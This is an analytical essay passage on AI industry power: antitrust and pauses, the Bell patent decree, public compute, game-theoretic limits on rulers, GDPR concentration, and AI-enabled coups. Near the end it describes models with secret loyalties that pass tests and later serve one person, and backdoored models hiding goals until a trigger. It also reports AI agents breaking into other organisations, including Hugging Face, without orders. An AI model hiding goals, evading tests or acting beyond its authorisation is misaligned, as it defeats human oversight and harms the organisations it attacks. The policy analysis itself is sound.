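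The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress. American courts require more than similar behaviour to prove coordination, because companies may respond independently to the same events. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work in the summer of 2026 after their own models had broken into other organisations, so each had a reason to stop without consulting the other. Messages in which they promised each other to pause would be much stronger evidence.

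The administration's objection has some merit, but whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on whom it binds. If five leading developers paused for six months and nobody else did, the best open-weight developers, who are about four months behind, could catch up and weaken the leaders' position. The leaders would gain real protection from competitors if they could also agree not to rent chips to developers who refused to join, or if the safety tests in the agreement cost so much that only they could pay for them.

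A law that slows every developer would avoid the antitrust problem. The Sherman Act restricts private agreements, and American courts let competitors lobby together for legislation even when it would help them against their rivals. Congress could also grant a narrow antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor agreements between competitors, with officials supervising the meetings. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment supplies. A similar exemption for AI could cover the length of a pause and the tests that end it, but exclude prices, customers and chip supplies. The supervising officials would have to be independent enough to notice when a safety meeting turned into a discussion of market shares.

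### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

One way to disperse a technology company's advantage is to make it share its patents, and there is good historical evidence on this. In 1949 the US government accused the Bell telephone system of shutting other telephone equipment makers out of the market. Bell ran most of the country's telephone network, bought its equipment from its subsidiary Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had recently invented the transistor.

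The government wanted to separate Western Electric from Bell, but in 1956 it settled for a consent decree that let Bell keep the company. In return, Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents to American companies without royalties, and charge no more than reasonable royalties on later ones. The decree also confined Bell largely to the telephone business.

Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer studied the decree's effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, since inventors normally cite the earlier patents they build on. They compared each Bell patent with patents from the same year and field of technology that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. If citations to both groups would have changed in the same way without the decree, a difference after 1956 shows its effect.

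Over the following five years, Bell's patents received about 17% more citations than the comparison suggests they would have without the decree. Much of the increase came from young and small companies. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention. Electronics was also changing quickly in the 1950s, but other patents in the same field should have benefited from that change too.

The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. An inventor could use Bell's patents to make a hearing aid or a computer and sell it without competing with Bell. But anyone who made a better telephone exchange still had to sell it to Bell, which bought from Western Electric, so free access to the technology did not help where Bell controlled the customers. In a later paper, Watzinger and Schnitzer found that other companies patented more in telecommunications after the government broke up Bell in 1984.

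These findings support the critics of the search remedies. Google must share data with rivals but may keep paying Apple for the default position, so a rival can build a better search engine and still fail to reach users. The annual contracts help only if Apple and the phone makers have a good enough reason to change the default.

### Why weights and chips are harder to share

Bell's patents were already public, and the decree let other companies use the inventions without a fee while Bell kept using them. The trained weights of a closed model are secret, so a court that ordered a developer to license them would also have to make it hand over the file, and a leak by any licensee would be permanent.

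The benefits would also fade faster than those of Bell's patents. An American patent lasted 17 years in 1956, and many of Bell's stayed useful for much of that time. Competitors match a frontier model within months. If a case about a model took as long as the search case, the winner would receive a model no better than ones that had been free to download for years.

Sharing model weights does little for a company that cannot run them, and chips are harder to share than weights. If a court ordered Google to let start-ups use 10,000 of its chips, Google would lose the use of them, whereas Bell could keep using the patents it had to license under the 1956 decree. Someone would also have to set the price and decide which start-ups got access first. Google might buy fewer chips if it expected further orders. The 1956 decree carried less of that risk because the research behind the free patents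 was finished and Bell could still charge for new ones.

Software such as Nvidia's CUDA resembles Bell's patents more closely. If a court found that Nvidia had broken the law, it could let competitors make chips that run CUDA programs, and Nvidia's own customers would lose nothing.

### Public computing

A government that wants more organisations to have compute can buy it for them without proving that anyone broke the law. In January 2024, the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to public supercomputers and donated commercial services. California's safety law, SB 53, also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the state funds it. The first step is a report due by 1 January 2027.

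The European Union announced €20 billion in February 2025 towards up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. It already had several public supercomputers, the largest being JUPITER in Germany. Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025. India instead pays part of the bill when start-ups and researchers rent chips from approved private companies, bringing the price below a dollar an hour.

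The table compares what these programmes had delivered by the end of 2025 with the 1,743,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI was using. The European and British machines use Nvidia's GH200, whose graphics processor is about as fast as an H100. The Indian figure assumes that the average chip matches an H100, which is probably generous, and the American figure assumes that the published capacity refers to 16-bit operations.

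| Programme | Capacity delivered | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource (pilot) | About 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its launch | 3,800 | 0.2% |
| CalCompute | None | 0 | 0% |
| EU gigafactories | None | 0 | 0% |
| JUPITER (EU and Germany) | About 24,000 chips | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 chips | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips of various types | 38,000 | 2.2% |

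Together, the listed public machines have about 71,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, so on average it added that much every 20 days. The list omits smaller public machines, but including them would not change the comparison much.

The planned gigafactories are a more serious attempt. If all five opened with chips 2.3 times as fast as an H100, they would provide 1.15 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, they would provide only a sixth as much as OpenAI had. The American programme was never planned on that scale. In 2023 its planners proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, less than half of what Anthropic reportedly spent on compute in one quarter of 2026.

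Public programmes can still help a new developer get started. India's programme gave the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Sarvam has since released its own models. Compute on this scale can also support research that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent tests of their safety claims. But this much compute cannot serve hundreds of millions of users, so a successful start-up will soon have to rent from a large cloud company.

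The money also goes to the existing suppliers. JUPITER and Isambard-AI both run on Nvidia chips, India's subsidies go to private cloud companies, and Nvidia and Microsoft donated tens of millions of dollars' worth of services to the American pilot. A university that depends on donated cloud credit may hesitate to publish an unflattering study of the donor. Buying from several chip makers would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but researchers would have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA platform.

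Whoever allocates time on public computers decides which projects go ahead, as the ministry does in the case of the 20% cap. Europe's public computers are spread across several countries, which have their own allocation committees, so a team that is refused time on a national machine in Germany may still find partners and computing time in Italy or Spain.

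## The argument that regulation only changes who holds the power

A committee that can refuse a start-up time on a public computer has a power that only cloud companies used to have. According to the redirection argument, every effective rule ends in much this way. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that anyone who wants to limit a sovereign must submit to a power that can limit him, which has to be greater still. Applied to AI companies, the argument runs as follows:

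1. A strong actor gives way only to a stronger one.
2. Whoever can stop a strong actor therefore holds at least as much power as it does.
3. So regulation moves power to the enforcer and cannot reduce it.

The June 2026 order fits this argument well, since only the US government could have made Anthropic withdraw its models overnight, and officials had more say over the next release afterwards. Hobbes argued that somebody must hold unlimited power, because a judge who can punish the sovereign needs another judge above him, and so on without end. If he was right, the public can choose only whether companies or governments dominate AI.

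### How two weak groups can restrain a ruler

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler may be stronger than any one group and still need some groups to cooperate. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) reduces the problem to a sovereign and two citizens. The figures below are invented for illustration.

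A ruler governs two provinces, North and South, which earn 10 each a year. He can leave both alone and gain nothing, or try to take 4 from North. Each province then obeys or resists. Resistance costs a province 1 and succeeds only if both resist. If both do, North keeps its money and the ruler loses 5. The table shows the results if he tries to take the money, in the order ruler, North, South.

| | South obeys | South resists |
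|---|---|---|
| North obeys | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 6, 9 |
| North resists | 4, 5, 10 | −5, 9, 9 |

South does better by obeying, whatever North does. North knows this, and since resisting alone would leave it with 5 instead of 6, it obeys too. The ruler gets his money, although the provinces could have stopped him by resisting together. If he took 4 from both at once, each would have 9 if both resisted and only 6 if both obeyed, so they would share a reason to resist. He therefore does better by taking from one province at a time.

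South's choice can change if the game continues. Suppose everyone knows that if one province abandons the other, they will never cooperate again, and the ruler will take 4 every year from a province chosen by coin toss. By obeying today, South saves 1 but expects to lose 2 in every later year. If δ is what a unit of next year's income is worth to South today, resisting pays when

1 < 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ)

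This holds whenever δ is above one third. The ruler then expects both provinces to resist, so he leaves North alone and neither province has to resist.

The provinces also have to recognise the same act as a breach. If the ruler calls the 4 an emergency tax, North may consider it robbery while South considers it ordinary government. With a public rule, such as "no tax without a vote of the assembly", each province knows when to resist and can expect the other to do the same. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because the ruler has his own reasons to respect them. One of his cases is England's Glorious Revolution. The Whigs and Tories were bitter opponents until James II antagonised both. After he fled, the Declaration of Rights listed royal acts that Parliament considered illegal.

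The ruler might instead buy South's support with half of what he takes from North, much as the elite buys influence in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. South would then earn 12 a year, as long as he kept paying. But a leader is tempted to deny his debts to past supporters. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) analyses this problem and proposes a court or council where supporters can judge the leader together and bring him down if he cheats them. A leader who accepts this limit can recruit more supporters, which makes him stronger against his rivals.

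A cloud company gains from courts that can hold it to a five-year lease, because few developers would commit to paying for five years if the company could break the lease at will. This counts against the idea that power is a fixed quantity that rules can only move around.

### Who decides what counts as a breach

A defender of the redirection argument could reply that the power has passed to whoever interprets the rule. If both provinces resist whenever a court tells them to, the judges now seem to hold the power.

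*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) shows why the judges' power may be quite limited. In the paper's model, a seller deals with two buyers, each with a private view of what counts as cheating. A public institution with no police declares which acts are wrongful. When it condemns the seller, the buyers can refuse to trade for one period, but this deters cheating only if both refuse. A buyer who has not been cheated still has a reason to join the boycott, because if she stays out, the seller and the other buyer conclude that she no longer finds the institution's rulings worth enforcing, and the seller can cheat both buyers from then on.

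Let V be the value of the goods to a buyer, P their price, θ the chance in each period that the seller gets an opportunity to cheat her, and δ the weight she gives to the next period. Let r be the share of what she considers cheating that the institution also condemns. If she is sure the other buyer will join, it follows from the model's assumptions that a boycott is worthwhile when

r ≥ (1 − δ) × [(1 − θ)V − P] / (δθV)

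Suppose two start-ups each pay a cloud company $60 million a quarter for computing worth $100 million to them. Each quarter there is a 20% chance that the company can give a start-up's chips to someone else and leave the start-up with nothing. A start-up that skips a quarter gives up an expected profit of $20 million. If δ is 0.9, joining pays as long as the institution condemns at least 11% of what the start-up considers cheating. If δ is 0.6, the institution must condemn at least 67%.

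In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast criticise social scientists who equate law with a stable government capable of enforcing it. Their examples of legal order without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush. In such an order, a legal institution can make some bad rulings and keep its influence, but people will stop enforcing its rulings if it no longer serves their interests. They argue that it therefore needs general, stable and impersonal rules, with a procedure open to new kinds of complaint. The examples show only that such an order can exist, not that it will arise where people need it.

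It is also harder to keep up in a large group. de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in a draft of *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, use a model in which members pay for a common benefit and all stop paying if anyone cheats. If each member's contribution of 1 produces b in benefits, shared equally, the largest group that can cooperate without an enforcer is

n* = b(1 − δ) / (1 − bδ)

Suppose AI developers agree to take precautions, with b at 1.2 and δ at 0.8. The formula gives a limit of six developers. With a seventh, each would gain more by cheating than it would lose when the agreement collapsed. Dispersing compute among more developers may therefore require a central enforcer. The redirection argument is most persuasive here because, as the draft also says, a centre with enough power to police its members can use the same power to encroach on them.

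### Forbidding a model and using it

Suppose a regulator may block any AI model but may run one only to test it on the developer's own machines. The regulator owns no chips and keeps no copies of the weights. A developer builds a model that can break into bank networks, and the regulator forbids its release. The public cannot use the model, and the regulator's power to block it does not enable the regulator to break into banks.

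A ban on release alone leaves the developer with the most dangerous part of its power, because it can still use the model internally. If the regulator can also order the developer to delete the weights, nobody has the capability any more. If a ministry confiscated the weights instead, it could do everything the developer could do before, including break into banks. The regulator can also stop the developer, but it does not gain that capability by doing so.

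A veto can still be valuable to whoever holds it, as the payments attached to Nvidia's export licences show. Suppose a harmless model will earn its developer $500 million over the next year. An official who needs no reason to block it could demand a political favour worth almost that much. If a court reliably overturns baseless refusals within 30 days, a refusal costs the developer about $41 million plus legal fees, so the official can demand far less. Published standards and a duty to give reasons help the court recognise a baseless refusal.

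A government agency that receives a model for testing may also end up using it. If the agency is testing whether the model can break into foreign networks, it may be tempted to use the model for that purpose, or a spy agency in the same government may ask for a copy. Evaluators who work in the developer's offices reduce this risk if they can run tests but cannot take the weights away. But they then depend on the developer for machines and access, which makes it easier for the developer to hide something.

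A legislature can also divide the veto among several reviewers. Suppose three reviewers examine every model independently, and each objects to a dangerous model 80% of the time and to a harmless one 10% of the time. The share of dangerous and harmless models blocked depends on how many objections it takes to block one.

| Objections needed | Dangerous models blocked | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
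| One | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

If one objection is enough to block a model, any reviewer can demand something in return for not objecting. Requiring three objections prevents a reviewer from doing this alone, but it lets nearly half of the dangerous models through. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise, but only if the reviewers are independent. Three reviewers who all rely on the developer's own test results will tend to make the same mistakes.

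In practice, institutions usually divide regulatory work by function. The legislature sets the standard, an auditor establishes the facts, an agency decides and a court hears appeals. State laws add a further safeguard, because a president who gains control of the federal agency does not also control California's attorney general. None of these bodies could run the developer's business, and each can obstruct the others. This division causes delay, and a developer may exploit disagreements between the bodies.

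### What a privacy law did to market shares

Some of the best evidence for this argument is about power moving from weak companies to strong ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, limits how companies may process personal data. Websites commonly use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors collect personal data.

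Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied more than 27,000 popular websites. Software that appeared to be a user in France visited each site in the two days before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by early December, recording which vendors' domains the site contacted. One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 14.9%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration among the vendors, measured by the Herfindahl index, had risen by about 17%, from 146 to 171.

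Websites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, and then dropped one of the two, 98.9% kept Google's. The concentration index fell by 6% among vendors other than Google and Facebook, so those two companies account for the whole increase in concentration. Websites may have preferred large vendors because their products were better or because using them seemed less legally risky.

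For a few weeks, the law reduced the reach of both large and small vendors. The top two vendors' share of all links between websites and vendors rose from 9.8% to 10.5%, but the total number of links fell by about 15%, so the top two lost roughly 9% of their links while the other vendors together lost about 16%. The larger proportional loss for smaller vendors is bad for competition, but the decline across both groups does not fit the claim that regulation can only move power. The study counts links, not revenue or prices, so it cannot show whether the large vendors earned more from the links they kept.

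The drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had both disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where sites still used 6.3% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no valid control group, because websites outside the EU often applied the new rules too. They trust the results for the first week most, since vendor use had been growing before the deadline and would probably have kept growing without the law. Websites may also have gone back to their old habits because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry over these practices until late 2020.

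AI laws could favour large developers in a similar way. The revenue test in the three American state laws spares most small developers the main costs of compliance, but it does not reassure cautious customers, who seem to have been the main cause of concentration in the privacy study. A bank that is liable for damage done by an AI model it uses may well choose a large developer with a clean audit report over a small one that the law exempts from audits. The small developer would gain more from a cheap, voluntary audit that counts in the bank's favour in court than from the exemption. Customers' caution may have a weaker effect than it did under the GDPR, because the three state laws put their duties on developers and not on customers, but nobody has measured it yet.

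An exemption becomes a problem if a small developer builds a dangerous model, because the rules would not apply to that developer. A small company approaching the revenue limit can also sell itself to a large one, which would add to the concentration the exemption was meant to prevent.

### If rulers no longer need people to obey

North and South can restrain their ruler only because he needs their cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an order. If machines did all of this work and obeyed one person, joint resistance would no longer give North the 9 shown in the payoff table or leave the ruler 5 worse off. The ruler would still take his 4, leaving North with 5 and South with 9, and neither would have a reason to resist, however clear the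 rule was.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, which would behave normally in tests and later serve him. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually to military robots. Researchers have already trained experimental models that conceal a goal until a particular signal appears. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political takeover.

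The number of such systems could be very large. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations a second available by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The company could therefore run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI system as efficient as a brain. This estimate is very uncertain, but even at the low end, one person in control of these systems would have a million tireless experts working for them.

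All of this assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts and can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, say such systems are far beyond those of the time. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. A plotter would also have to trust his AI systems not to act without orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He would still need foreign chip factories and people to repair power lines until machines could do that work. But a supplier's refusal takes months to have an effect, while a coup can succeed in days.

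The proposed safeguards are meant to restore some of the lost refusals. Developers would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Independent teams would inspect the models, training data and code, and security measures would have to work even against the company's own senior executives. Developers would also share their best systems with several independent institutions, so that a court or legislature could have expert help as good as the plotter's. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person controlled enough of it to stage a coup.

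Suppose an army has 2,000 armed drones from each of five suppliers, and each supplier's software refuses orders to fire on the national parliament. A general who wants to use all 10,000 has to defeat five sets of safeguards, and any supplier might notice and raise the alarm. If one company supplies them all, he needs only one accomplice there. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so one supplier's 2,000 drones might be enough if the rest stayed idle.

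The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows one obstacle to such safeguards, since an appeals court let the Pentagon treat a model's trained refusals as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had demanded the model only for lawful uses, which a coup is not, so a refusal to take part in one would be a different case. But a company that fears losing its contracts may hesitate to build in any refusal its customer has not approved.

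Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while working toward a coup, but they think others, such as technically enforced terms of service, would be harder for one person to remove. They also argue that leaders should agree on safeguards now, while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup. This argument is plausible for rivals of similar strength but less convincing for a leader who already expects to win.

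### One government-led project

The same risk applies to a proposal to replace competing developers with one national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of such a project, partly because he thought start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies.

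A single project could guard one set of weights instead of five. It could stop for safety tests without losing customers to a domestic competitor or needing an antitrust exemption. Elected officials would also make decisions that a few chief executives make now, which appeals to people who think nobody chose those executives to govern.

Davidson and colleagues advise against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because a coup is much more likely with only one leading project, though they add that having several competing projects would not remove the danger. A government with the only frontier model could also use frontier AI itself while forbidding it to others. Its inspectors would have no comparable system to help them look for secret loyalties in the model, and staff who objected to an order could not take their skills to a domestic competitor. Other countries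 might see the project as an attempt at military dominance, which might push China to move faster.

Whether a government should centralise AI development depends mainly on whether theft and reckless competition are more dangerous than abuse by the people in charge. A government might reduce theft without merging the developers, for instance by housing several of them in data centres that it guards but does not control. The developers could still race each other, so the government would also need a law on testing. If it does centralise, Davidson and colleagues want the plan to include protections against a coup from the start, because a leader who already controls the project has little reason to add them.

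### When power shrinks, spreads or changes hands

Suppose a legislature bans models that can shut down an electricity grid. The ban constrains power if it covers the army and the regulator as well as companies, and if enough engineers, suppliers and officials would refuse to help anyone who broke it. If the ban exempts the defence ministry, the ministry has a capability that nobody else may have. If the regulator can grant exceptions as it likes, companies will compete for its favour, and some of their power will pass to its officials.

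If the legislature instead wants several organisations to be able to build defensive models, licensing a leading developer's technology to them is not enough. They also need chips and, as the Bell decree showed, customers that the leading developer does not control. If they all rent chips from the same cloud company, that company can stop every one of them by refusing service, even if they have licences.
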